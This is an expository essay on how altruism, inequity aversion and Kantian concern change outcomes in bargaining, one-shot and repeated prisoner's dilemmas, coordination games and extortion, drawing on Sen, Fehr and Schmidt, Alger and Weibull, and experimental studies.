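# How caring about others or about a cause changes bargaining, prisoner's dilemmas and extortion

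## What it means to broaden self-interest

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Researchers use it to analyse price wars, arms races, wage talks and kidnappings. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In most textbook games the payoff is something the player gets for itself, usually money, and each player tries to get as much of it as possible. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised this picture of human beings in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. He began from a line that Francis Edgeworth, one of the founders of mathematical economics, published in 1881: the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest".

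Many people break the principle by sending money to relatives, taking risks for comrades or giving up careers for a political movement. When a player cares about other people or a cause, the usual results about cooperation, bargaining and threats need reworking, and it isn't obvious how they will change. For example, caring about something beyond herself could make a person harder or easier to extort. Threats against her alone may lose some of their force, but an extortionist can also threaten what she cares about, and many parents of a kidnapped child would pay almost anything.

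### Material payoffs and what a player maximises

A player's material payoff, written π, is what it gets in money, goods or years of life, not counting any concern for others. Its utility, written u, is a number that is higher for outcomes the player wants more. For a selfish player, the two are the same. CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, uses the term "social preferences" for cases where they differ because the player's utility also depends on what happens to other people.

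"Broadened self-interest" covers preferences in which the gains and losses of other people, a group or a cause count as the agent's own. An agent's protected interests include everything whose loss it counts as a loss to itself. Any agent that maximises its own utility is selfish in a trivial sense, whatever that utility contains. Sobel (2005) accepts this in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, a survey of this literature, but uses "selfish" only for preferences that do not directly depend on what others consume, which is the useful sense.

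A small game helps to make this concrete. In the donation game, two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player b, where b is greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1 the material payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
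|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player is 1 unit richer if it defects, whatever the other does. Yet both players get 2 if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint advantage. All the entries are material payoffs, which must be converted into utilities before we can predict what a player will do. There are several ways to do that.

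### Three formulas

The simplest is to add the other's payoff, multiplied by a weight:

u = π(own) + α·π(other)

The weight on others, α, is how much a player values one unit for the other player relative to one unit for itself. At 0 the player is selfish, and at 1 it cares equally about both. A negative α means the player is spiteful and will give up money to make the other poorer. In the top right cell of the matrix, the player cooperates and loses 1, while the other defects and gains 3. With α = 0.5, the player's utility is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so it still prefers this outcome to mutual defection, which is worth 0, even though it has lost money.

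Edgeworth wrote down nearly the same formula in the same book as his first principle, except that he put the weight on the other's utility rather than the other's material payoff. He supposed two contractors who feel some sympathy for each other, as he thought people already did in domestic contracts and might one day do in political ones. In their calmer moments, he suggested, each would maximise its own utility plus λ times the other's, and he called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy. Two selfish contractors can usually settle on any of a range of deals, none of which they could change without hurting one of them. Edgeworth concluded that sympathy shortens this range from both ends, and that as the coefficients grow, the range closes in on the deal with the greatest total utility.

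A constant α is a simplification that fails in an example from CORE Econ's textbook. Zoë, a student, wins £200 and may share it with her flatmate Yvonne. When each has £120, Zoë would give up only £4 to get Yvonne another £10, which corresponds to a weight of 0.4. If that weight were constant, she would keep the whole prize, because she would value each pound given to Yvonne at only 40p. Instead she gives away £60, because her concern for Yvonne grows as Yvonne's share gets smaller relative to Zoë's. The linear formula is still good enough for most of the arguments about threats, which depend on whether a weight is large or small and whom it applies to.

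Some people care less about the other's total than about the gap. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed this formula for two players:

u = π(own) − φ·max(π(other) − π(own), 0) − β·max(π(own) − π(other), 0)

The first weight, φ, applies when the player is behind, and the second, β, applies when it is ahead. In the top right cell the player is 4 units behind, so with φ = 0.5 its utility is −1 − 0.5 × 4 = −3. The player with α = 0.5 was content with this cell, but the inequity-averse player finds it worse than the loss of money alone.

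Fehr and Schmidt limit the weights by assuming that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (φ ≥ β), and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. One with β = 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on φ. With φ = 4, a player who is behind will pay a dollar to destroy $1.25 of the other's money, and Fehr and Schmidt think behaviour in bargaining experiments shows that some people are like this. Inequity aversion therefore includes a good deal of what looks like spite towards people who are better off. They also think some people enjoy being ahead (a negative β), but leave them out because they make almost no difference to the experiments the paper examines.

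The third formula comes from Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*:

u = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the player's own material payoff when it plays x and the other plays y, and π(x, x) is what it would get if the other also played x. The Kantian weight κ is how much the player cares about that hypothetical payoff. The name refers to Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everybody to follow. At κ = 0 the player is selfish, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did it. For the top right cell with κ = 0.5, the actual payoff is −1 and the payoff if both cooperated is 2, so u = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5.

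That is the same number as for α = 0.5, but the reasons differ, and so do the numbers elsewhere in the matrix. Suppose the player defects against a cooperator. The player with α = 0.5 gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, where the 0.5 deducted is half of the other's loss. The Kantian gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, because universal defection would yield nothing. Both terms in the Kantian formula are payoffs to the player itself, so the formula doesn't include anyone else's welfare. Kantian reasoning is related to team reasoning, in which players ask what the group should do. It has to be adapted for extortion, because Alger and Weibull define it for players who choose from the same set of strategies, and an extorter and a target do not. A natural adaptation is to have the target ask what would happen if every target responded as it does.

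These formulas keep the weights fixed whatever the other player does, but Sobel gives reasons to doubt that people are so steady. He describes "intrinsic reciprocity", where a person's weight on another rises after kind treatment and falls, possibly below zero, after unkind treatment. This matters for threats, because a target who started with some goodwill towards a stranger may have none left once the stranger has made a demand. Sobel also warns that a modeller who may put anything into the utility function can explain any behaviour after the fact, which makes the general approach nearly impossible to reject, even though specific models are easy to reject. The formulas are useful only if the weights stay the same from one situation to the next.

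### Caring about a cause

A cause is not a player and has no payoff of its own. It enters the utility function as a state of the world, S, with its own weight, w:

u = π(own) + w·S

S could be the number of hectares of forest still standing or the number of people who can vote. Suppose the other player in the donation game runs a nature reserve and uses each unit it receives to protect 10 hectares of forest, and the player values each hectare at 0.05 units. Cooperating then costs the player 1 unit and protects 30 hectares, so the player's utility is −1 + 0.05 × 30 = 0.5, the same as for the player with α = 0.5. But if the other player sells the reserve and spends the money on a boat, the player who values forest no longer has a reason to cooperate, while a player who cared about the other person would be as willing as before.

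People can also value their own part in a cause more than the cause itself. Economists speak of a "warm glow" when a giver wants the act of giving itself. Someone who donates to protect a forest for the warm glow is happy to have donated even if the forest later burns down. Only a donor who values the forest itself has much to fear from an arsonist's threat.

Devotion to a cause can be hard to observe. Sobel points out that a subject in an experiment may take as much money as possible in order to give it to deserving people afterwards, in which case laboratory games would overstate how selfish people are. He also notes that subjects may behave better than usual in front of experimenters and fellow subjects because a reputation for generosity could benefit them later, which would have the opposite effect.

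### Far-sighted selfishness, sympathy and commitment

That last possibility, being generous for the sake of later benefits, is still ordinary self-interest rather than the broadened kind. A shopkeeper who gives honest change to keep her customers has α = 0. She adds up only her own payoffs over a longer period, usually discounting later ones. Game theorists have shown that this alone can support a lot of cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly, which makes it easy to confuse with real concern.

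Far-sighted self-interest and caring about what happens to others sometimes lead to different behavior. Sobel imagines Paul, an executive whom Marsha fires after more than ten years and who then sabotages the company's files. If Paul wants a reputation as somebody not to be pushed around, other people have to find out that he did it, and he has less reason to do it the closer he is to retirement. If he just wants to hurt Marsha for firing him, his age makes no difference and he gains nothing from letting people know he did it. The same test works for kindness, since a far-sighted egoist stops cooperating when there are no future benefits to protect, but an altruist has no reason to stop then.

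Sen draws a different distinction, between sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's fortunes directly affect one's own welfare, as when knowing about torture makes someone sick. Someone who feels no worse for knowing about it, but thinks it wrong and is ready to act against it, shows commitment. Sen thought that action from sympathy is "in an important sense egoistic", because the sympathetic person is pleased at others' pleasure and pained by their pain, and so may serve her own utility by helping. Peacock (2019) qualifies this in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*. A sympathetic person may be aiming at someone else's good, with her own good feeling only a by-product. Sympathy also need not lead to action, since one can suffer over a misfortune one has no power to change. On Peacock's reading, whether a choice shows commitment depends on the person's reason for making it,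 not on how much welfare she expects from it.

*Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality*, an essay on philanthropy, divides the self-interest assumed in economics into three assumptions that Sen had identified: a person's welfare is self-centred, her only goal is her own welfare, and she chooses only in pursuit of her own goals. Sympathy requires giving up the first assumption but is compatible with the other two. Commitment can violate those two as well. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) credits the economist Gary Becker and others with broadening the content of self-interest, but objects that they still treat rationality as the pursuit of it. He argues that a person can have good reason to follow rules that go beyond her own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others.

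This distinction matters for the theory of threats. The α formula describes sympathy well: an agent with a positive α towards a hostage compares losses and pays if refusing would mean the greater loss. An agent committed to never paying kidnappers may feel the hostage's danger just as strongly and still refuse, because she doesn't decide by comparing losses. Broadened self-interest in the strict sense covers only the first agent. It can cover the second if her rule is redescribed as something she values, but then the formula risks explaining any choice she could make.

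### Equilibrium, threats and the difference between extortion and trade

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can increase its own utility by changing only its own strategy. For selfish players in the donation game, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Because equilibria depend on utility, changing what players care about can change the equilibria even when the monetary payoffs stay the same.

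When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Sobel illustrates this with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects, leaving both with nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, the proposer offers half because the responder threatens to reject anything less. But a responder who cares only about money would not carry out the threat, since a third of the sum is better than nothing. Theorists therefore often require subgame perfection, which means that each player's plan must be optimal at every point of the game, including points the players never reach. A threat is credible if the party making it would carry it out if refused, or is bound to do so. Preferences can make a threat credible. A responder with α = −0.5 towards the proposer would reject any share below a third, because the proposer's gain would annoy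 her more than her own share would please her.

The disagreement point is what each bargainer gets if they make no deal. When two people haggle over a used car, it is that one keeps the car and the other keeps the money. An extorter makes a threat that worsens the disagreement point of another party, the target, and demands a concession in exchange for not carrying it out.

Extortion is often easy to tell apart from trade, but not by the target's payoffs alone. Suppose a mechanic asks 3 units to repair a broken car that is worth 4 to its owner when it runs, and a thug asks 3 units not to smash a working car worth 4 to its owner. Each owner must choose between paying 3 and doing without a car worth 4. The two cases differ in their baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. The mechanic's customer can end up better off than at her baseline, while the thug's victim ends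 up worse off than at his whichever option he takes.

Whether a proposal counts as extortion or trade therefore depends on the baseline, and there are several candidates. If the baseline is what happens when the other party does nothing, the thug is an extorter, but a boat owner who asks a drowning swimmer for all his savings is an honest trader. If it is what the other party ought to do, the boat owner is an extorter too, but the definition now includes a moral theory. A third candidate is what the other party would do if it knew that the target would never respond to incentives. The thug would then leave the car alone, since smashing it takes effort and earns nothing. But a thug who enjoys smashing cars would go ahead, so his demand would count as an offer to refrain, and this baseline therefore rewards people for acquiring or faking a taste for destruction. A more practical test is whether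 the target wants to attract more such proposals. Car owners are glad when mechanics invest in tools, but they don't want thugs to invest in finding out where they park.

I know of no baseline that handles every case. In a strike, for example, each side can accuse the other of extortion. Kidnapping for ransom and threats of violence are easier cases. A kidnapper would harm nobody by doing nothing, ought to do nothing, and would ordinarily have no reason to take a hostage from people who never pay.

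### Who has been included

"Caring about others" leaves open which others. How such caring affects a person's response to threats depends almost entirely on the answer. Sobel raises the same problem for experiments, where modellers routinely assume that subjects care about the other players but not about the experimenter, who is also a person with a budget. In Fehr and Schmidt's model with more than two players, each person compares himself with every other player and ignores inequality among the rest. They regard the choice of reference group as ultimately an empirical question.

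Suppose an extorter demands 3 units and will credibly inflict a loss of 4 on the target if refused, at no cost or benefit to itself. A selfish target pays. Now let the target put a weight of 0.5 on one additional party at a time:

| Party the target also counts | Utility if it pays | Utility if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −3 | −4 | Pay |
| The extorter, who receives the 3 | −1.5 | −4 | Pay |
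| A hostage, who loses 4 if the target refuses | −3 | −6 | Pay |
| Future victims, who together lose 4 if payment encourages more extortion | −5 | −4 | Refuse |

The last three rows use the same weight and the same threat to the target itself. Concern for the extorter makes paying less bad for the target, and concern for the hostage makes refusing worse, so both leave the target more willing to pay than a selfish one. Only concern for future victims makes it less willing. Concern for a cause favours refusing if the extorter would spend the ransom on attacking the cause, and paying if the extorter is threatening to destroy it. Real targets will often care about several parties at once. A target who gives a weight of 0.5 each to this hostage and to these future victims gets −5 from paying and −6 from refusing, so it pays.

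### Two ways to score an outcome

Any of these outcomes may rank differently in material terms than by the agent's own values. CORE Econ has an example with two farmers, Anil and Bala, who choose between a harmless method of pest control and a pesticide that damages the other's crop. If Bala uses the pesticide, Anil earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by using the harmless method. An altruistic Anil takes the 1. He ends up with less money than he could have had, and much less than Bala's 4. An observer who says that Bala has exploited him is right about the money, but by his own values Anil chose the better of the two outcomes open to him.

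Alger and Weibull include both scores in their model. Utility drives what individuals do, while material payoffs determine how well they succeed and hence which preferences survive selection. The material score is the right one for judging whether an altruist will still have money next year, but not whether the altruist has made a mistake.

An agent can still lose on the second score, its own utility. The inequity-averse player in the top right cell of the donation game gets −1 in money and −3 in utility. A target who pays to save a hostage does better by her own values than if she had refused, but worse than in the baseline, where the extorter never turned up. A target with α = 1 towards the extorter is a strange exception. It regards a payment of 3 as a transfer between two people who matter equally, so its utility from paying is −3 + 3 = 0, the same as the baseline. Such an agent could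 hand over everything it owns, one demand after another, without any loss by its own values.

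## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two gang members in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Whatever his partner does, a prisoner who testifies shortens his own sentence by one year and lengthens his partner's by two. A selfish prisoner therefore testifies. A prisoner who cares about his partner's years half as much as his own is indifferent between the two choices, and one who cares more than that should stay silent.

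### When cooperation becomes dominant

Counted in years of freedom, the prisoners are playing a donation game with c = 1 and b = 2. In any donation game, whatever the other is doing, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating changes its utility by

−c + α·b

When α is greater than c/b, cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. At exactly c/b the player is indifferent, and below it the player defects, as a selfish player would. In the standing example (b = 3, c = 1), the threshold is 1/3. A player with α = 0.5 gains 0.5 in utility by cooperating with anyone, while one with α = 0.25 would lose 0.25, so it defects.

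The Kantian weight κ has the same threshold. A Kantian who switches to cooperating loses c in the actual game, but the payoff it would get if both players acted alike rises from 0 to b − c. Its utility changes by (1 − κ)(−c) + κ(b − c), which simplifies to −c + κ·b. Observing choices in this game therefore cannot distinguish a Kantian from an altruist with the same weight.

Evolutionary biologists call this inequality Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who worked it out in the 1960s. A gene for helping relatives spreads when r·b > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient (1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins). With b = 3 and c = 1, natural selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. Here r measures how likely relatives are to share a gene, so an ant can follow the rule without caring about anything.

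### When the other player's choice matters

In the donation game, unlike in most prisoner's dilemmas, a player gives up the same amount by cooperating whether the other player cooperates or defects. The usual notation for the payoffs is T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S.

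Against a cooperator, an altruist compares R + αR from cooperating with T + αS from defecting. Against a defector, it compares S + αT with P + αP. It cooperates if

α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator

α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector

Both fractions are versions of c/b, what the player loses by cooperating divided by what the other player gains from it. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, derive these conditions and the Kantian ones, which have the same numerators but with the denominators swapped. A Kantian needs κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) to cooperate against a cooperator and κ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) to cooperate against a defector, as long as neither player randomises.

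| Game (T, R, P, S) | α against a cooperator | α against a defector | κ against a cooperator | κ against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (3, 2, 0, −1) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Outside the donation game there is a range of weights at which the player's best choice depends on what the other does. Two players with α = 0.5 fall inside this range in both of the lower games, and their utilities are as follows:

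| Outcome | Utility in 5, 3, 1, 0 | Utility in 4, 3, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 2.5 | 2 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1.5 | 3 |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each altruist wants to do the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a wall of snow. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than spend the night in the car. If neither altruist randomises, in equilibrium one cooperates and gets 0, while the other defects and gets 5. There is also an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 2/3, so both defect one time in nine. Both equilibria give a higher total than the 1 each that selfish players get, but a lower total than the 3 each from mutual cooperation.

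With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, each altruist wants to do the same as the other. This is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version that Capraro, Rodriguez Lara and Ruiz Martos (2020) use, the safe action pays the same whatever the other hunter does. In the game above, defecting pays a bit more if the other player cooperates than if they defect, but the players face the same problem. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and an altruist with α = 0.5 should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate. In the snowdrift game, the same altruist should cooperate only if that probability is at most 2/3. So two people who care about each other can still end up defecting in the stag hunt because neither trusts the other to cooperate.

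If a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector (T − R > P − S), altruists with intermediate weights face a snowdrift game. If the gain is larger against a defector, these altruists face a stag hunt. In the donation game both gains equal c, so there is no intermediate range of weights.

### An altruist against a selfish player

Now suppose only one of the players is an altruist. A selfish player always defects, so only the altruist's threshold against a defector matters. With α = 0.5, the three games turn out like this:

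| Game | Altruist's choice | Money: altruist, selfish player | Altruist's utility | Utility from its other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | Cooperate | −1, 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | Cooperate | 0, 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | Defect | 2, 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the donation game and in 5, 3, 1, 0, the altruist gets 1 unit less than if it had defected, and the selfish player gets the highest payoff in the game. Like Anil, who spared Bala's crop, the altruist has made no mistake by its own values, and it would still cooperate if it knew beforehand that the other player was selfish. In 4, 3, 2, 0 the altruist defects against a defector, because by cooperating it would lose 2 units and the other player would gain only 2, which the altruist values at 1 when α = 0.5.

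A Kantian with κ = 0.5 also cooperates with the selfish player in the first two games and defects in the third. Inequity aversion works differently. In the donation game, a player who defects on a cooperator ends up ahead by b + c, so an inequity-averse player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if its weight β on being ahead is at least c/(b + c), which is 1/4 in the standing example. It never cooperates with a defector, because that would cost it money and also put it behind. Inequity-averse players therefore face a stag hunt even in the donation game. With weights of 0.5 on being ahead and on being behind, such a player cooperates only if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is at least 3/4. It never knowingly lets a selfish player exploit it, although it may do so by mistake. The drawback is that two inequity-averse players who are suspicious of each other will both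 defect, whereas two altruists with α = 0.5 would both cooperate.

### How much concern a game requires

One can also ask how much concern for others a given game requires for a good outcome. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add to each player's payoff s times the combined payoff of all players, including that player. The selfishness level is the smallest s at which some outcome with the highest possible total is also a Nash equilibrium.

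In the donation game, mutual cooperation gives a player 2 and the pair 4, so the player's adjusted payoff is 2 + 4s. If the player alone defects, it gets 3 and the pair gets 2, so its adjusted payoff is 3 + 2s. The player cooperates when 2 + 4s ≥ 3 + 2s, so the selfishness level is 1/2, or c/(b − c) in general. This is larger than the earlier threshold of 1/3 only because the total also includes the player's own payoff. A player with s = 1/2 puts a weight of 1.5 on its own payoff and 0.5 on the other's, a ratio of 1/3. In general, α = s/(1 + s).

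The same calculation gives a selfishness level of 2 for payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and 1/2 for payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0. The second figure makes cooperation look somewhat easier than it is, since two altruists in that game can remain in mutual defection at any α up to 1, while in the donation game they cannot once α is above 1/3. The selfishness level does not reflect this difference because it requires only that some equilibrium be optimal. Apt and Schäfer consider requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but find that this is not always a meaningful measure.

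With more than two players, the selfishness level depends on how the benefits of cooperation are shared. If each cooperator gives up c to provide b to each of the n − 1 others, the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). For five players with b = 3 and c = 1, this is only 1/11, because each sacrifice helps four people. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot, and an organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among them. If the multiplier is 2, the selfishness level is 1/2 with four players and 0.98 with a hundred, because contributors get back less of what they put in as the group grows.

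The selfishness level is infinite for some games, such as Cournot competition, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. When the firms' joint profit is at its maximum, a slight increase in one firm's output raises its own profit while hardly reducing joint profit, so every firm with a finite s produces too much. Firms with a large s would still come very close to the maximum.

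### Coordination games

Altruists and Kantians with equal weights behave identically in some games. Alger and Weibull show this for a public goods game in which players choose how much to contribute. The two types can behave very differently in coordination games, where everybody wants to do what the others do.

Suppose each person in a group follows norm A or norm B. Any two followers of A give each other a, any two followers of B give each other b, and two people with different norms give each other nothing. A is the better norm (a > b), but everybody currently follows B. A selfish person who switched alone would lose their whole payoff. An altruist would lose just as much and would also take b away from each of the others, so they have even more reason to stay with B. Everybody following B is therefore an equilibrium at any α.

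A Kantian has another reason to switch, which is that everybody would be better off if everybody did. In a group of n, staying with B is worth (n − 1)b to a Kantian and switching alone is worth κ(n − 1)a. The bad norm therefore survives only if κ is at most b/a. With a = 2 and b = 1, a group of Kantians with κ = 0.6 would abandon it, but a group of perfect altruists might follow it forever.

A minority of strongly Kantian people can be enough to move a whole group from B to A. In an example from Alger and Weibull, the group has a hundred people and A is four times as good as B. People with κ = 0.25 switch even if nobody else does, those with κ = 0.1 switch once 14 others have, and selfish people switch once about a fifth of the group has.

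A lone Kantian can also do harm. In a group of five with a = 2 and b = 1, suppose four players are selfish and the fifth is a Kantian with κ = 0.6. When all five play B, each gets 4. If the Kantian switches to A, it gets nothing and the others get 3 each, so the total falls from 20 to 12. The selfish players have no reason to follow, since any one of them who joined the Kantian would get 2 instead of 3. An altruist in the Kantian's place would have stayed with B, avoiding this loss.

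### When altruists lower the total

Altruists can also make a group poorer. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study a large population of selfish people and altruists. The altruists choose whichever action raises the population's total payoff, given what the rest are doing, which amounts to α = 1. If a fraction u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

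W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P

Hill and colleagues use the term "altruistic perversity" for cases where a population with altruists can settle in an equilibrium with a lower average payoff than an all-selfish population would reach. They prove that this can happen only if W is convex and there are enough altruists. In a prisoner's dilemma, W is strictly convex when R + P > S + T, the same condition that gave middling altruists a stag hunt. The first few cooperators must also lower the total payoff, which requires 2P > S + T. The game with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0 narrowly fails this condition because 2P equals S + T.

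In their example, T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1. Mutual cooperation is barely better than mutual defection, and a person who cooperates with a defector gives up 19 so that the defector gains 2. A selfish population defects and averages 20. The average is lowest when 47% of the population cooperates, at about 16, a loss of 20%. At that point one more cooperator would not change the total, so altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the state is an equilibrium if altruists make up at least 47% of the population.

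This equilibrium is fragile, because if slightly more than 47% cooperate, every remaining altruist wants to cooperate too. But the result can be nearly as bad when they all do. If 60% of the population are altruists, all of them cooperating is a firm equilibrium, and the average payoff is about 16.3 by the formula for W. Their cooperation does better than universal defection only if they make up more than 94% of the population. Each altruist is right that defecting would lower the total, given what the others are doing. They would do better if they all defected together, but none of them can bring that about alone.

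Universal defection is still an equilibrium in this population, so altruists do not always cause the loss. They can cause one only when W is convex. In the donation game W is linear, and each additional cooperator raises the total by b − c. In Hill and colleagues' example of a concave W, where T = 6, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the average payoff rises from 2 to about 3.1 when three quarters of the population are altruists.

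### One-shot experiments

Many people cooperate in anonymous one-shot experiments where defecting would earn them more money. If they cooperate because they care about the other player, cooperation should become more common when the payoffs lower the thresholds. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments that varied the payoffs, with 1,993 participants in total. In a preliminary laboratory experiment, people played 15 different games. In the first main study, students and online workers played eight games without learning any results between games. The researchers chose the payoffs in these eight games to separate the effects of the temptation to defect on a cooperator, the risk of cooperating with a defector, and the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the second main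 study, each online worker played only one of the eight games, so they couldn't compare games or guess what the researchers wanted.

Cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation in all three experiments. Greater temptation reduced cooperation in the first main study, but had no significant effect when each person played a single game. Risk had no significant effect in any of the experiments. Friederike Mengel's earlier analysis of 73 games found that risk was the best predictor of cooperation, but Gächter and colleagues report that this result disappears when they leave out games that fail the usual conditions for a prisoner's dilemma.

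The formula with α fits this pattern fairly well. A higher R lowers the threshold against a cooperator, and a lower P lowers the threshold against a defector, so a larger gain from mutual cooperation should encourage cooperation. Changing T or S has opposing effects. Raising T makes defecting on a cooperator more tempting, but also makes cooperating with a defector a larger gift. Lowering S increases the loss from cooperating with a defector, but also makes defecting on a cooperator more harmful. For a Kantian, a higher T or a lower S can only discourage cooperation, so the absence of any effect of risk is harder to explain. This is only weak evidence for altruism over Kantian concern, because the experiments varied the payoffs and did not measure how much participants cared about others.

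Sequential games reveal more about individuals because the second mover does not have to guess what the other player did. Her replies to cooperation and to defection show which thresholds she meets. If she repays cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection in a donation game, she cannot have a fixed α, which implies the same reply to both. Inequity aversion would explain her behaviour.

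*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) used such a game to compare six utility functions. Subjects chose an action as first mover and a reply to each possible action as second mover, and stated what they expected other second movers to do. The 2017 working paper reports that some functions explained these choices clearly better than others, even after allowing for their numbers of free parameters. *Moral Preferences in Bargaining* (Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu, 2024) reports that the Kantian function was among the best. It also cites a 2021 experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger, who found that preferences varied a great deal but that Kantian concern described most subjects well. These results favour Kantian concern, unlike the missing effect of risk, and the evidence does not yet settle which formula is right.

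Explaining choices in one game is also easier than predicting what the same person will do in another. In one experiment, the same subjects played four games: an ultimatum game, a dictator game (in which one player alone divides a sum), a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The experimenters estimated each person's two weights for inequity aversion and tested them across the games. The weights predicted the group's average behavior with some success but did less well for individuals, and a person who seemed averse to inequality in one game often did not in another.

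## Repeated play, punishment and extortionate strategies

When the players in a prisoner's dilemma expect to meet again, each can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now, which can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. Caring about the other player makes defecting less tempting, but it can also make a player reluctant to punish defection. Repetition also allows a form of extortion, in which one player rewards the other's cooperation just enough to sustain it and takes most of the gains.

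### The patience cooperation requires

Suppose both players in the donation game cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. Whether it sustains cooperation depends on the discount factor δ, the value a player puts on one unit in the next round relative to one unit now. A δ of 0.9 can mean that the player is slightly impatient, or that the game has a 10% chance of ending before the next round.

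While both cooperate, a player with a weight of α on the other gets a utility of (1 + α)(b − c) per round. If it defects, it gets b − αc once and nothing afterwards. A utility of x in every round is worth x/(1 − δ) in total, so the player keeps cooperating if

(1 + α)(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − αc

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (c − αb)/(b − αc)

In the standing example (b = 3, c = 1), selfish players need a δ of at least 1/3 to sustain cooperation. With α = 0.2, a player gets 2.4 per round from mutual cooperation and 2.8 from a single defection, and the required δ falls to 1/7. At α = 1/3 it falls to zero, because cooperation is already dominant in a single round. Kantian concern lowers the required δ slightly less. Two players with κ = 0.2 need a δ of 1/6, by the formula in Alger and Weibull.

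The threat to stop cooperating must also be credible. Altruists with α above 1/3 wouldn't carry it out, because they would rather cooperate with a defector than defect forever, but they don't need the threat to cooperate. Altruists with a lower α do need it, and they are selfish enough to carry it out. In the donation game, then, more altruism never makes cooperation harder for players who use grim trigger.

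### When altruists will not punish

This convenient match between needing a threat and being willing to carry it out fails in other prisoner's dilemmas. Alger and Weibull give an example with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, where grim trigger has these results:

| Weight on the other (α) | Patience needed for grim trigger to work |
|---|---|
| 0 | δ of at least 1/2 |
| 0.25 | δ of at least 1/3 |
| Between 0.25 and 2/3 | Fails at any δ |
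| 2/3 or more | None, since nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator |

Two players with α = 0.5 each get a utility of 9 per round from mutual cooperation and would get 10 from defecting on a cooperator, so each is still tempted to defect. After a defection, grim trigger requires the victim to defect too, which gives it a utility of 3 per round. The victim would get 5 by cooperating and letting the defector take its 10, so it prefers not to punish, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter a partner who knows this.

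These are the altruists who faced a snowdrift game when they played only once, and the problem arises whenever T − R is greater than P − S. It doesn't arise when T, R, P and S are 10, 8, 4 and 0, and altruism then only makes cooperation easier. Alger and Weibull claim that Kantians never have this problem when T − R is greater than P − S, but their conditions seem to contradict this. With payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, the conditions imply that grim trigger fails for κ between 1/3 and 1/2.

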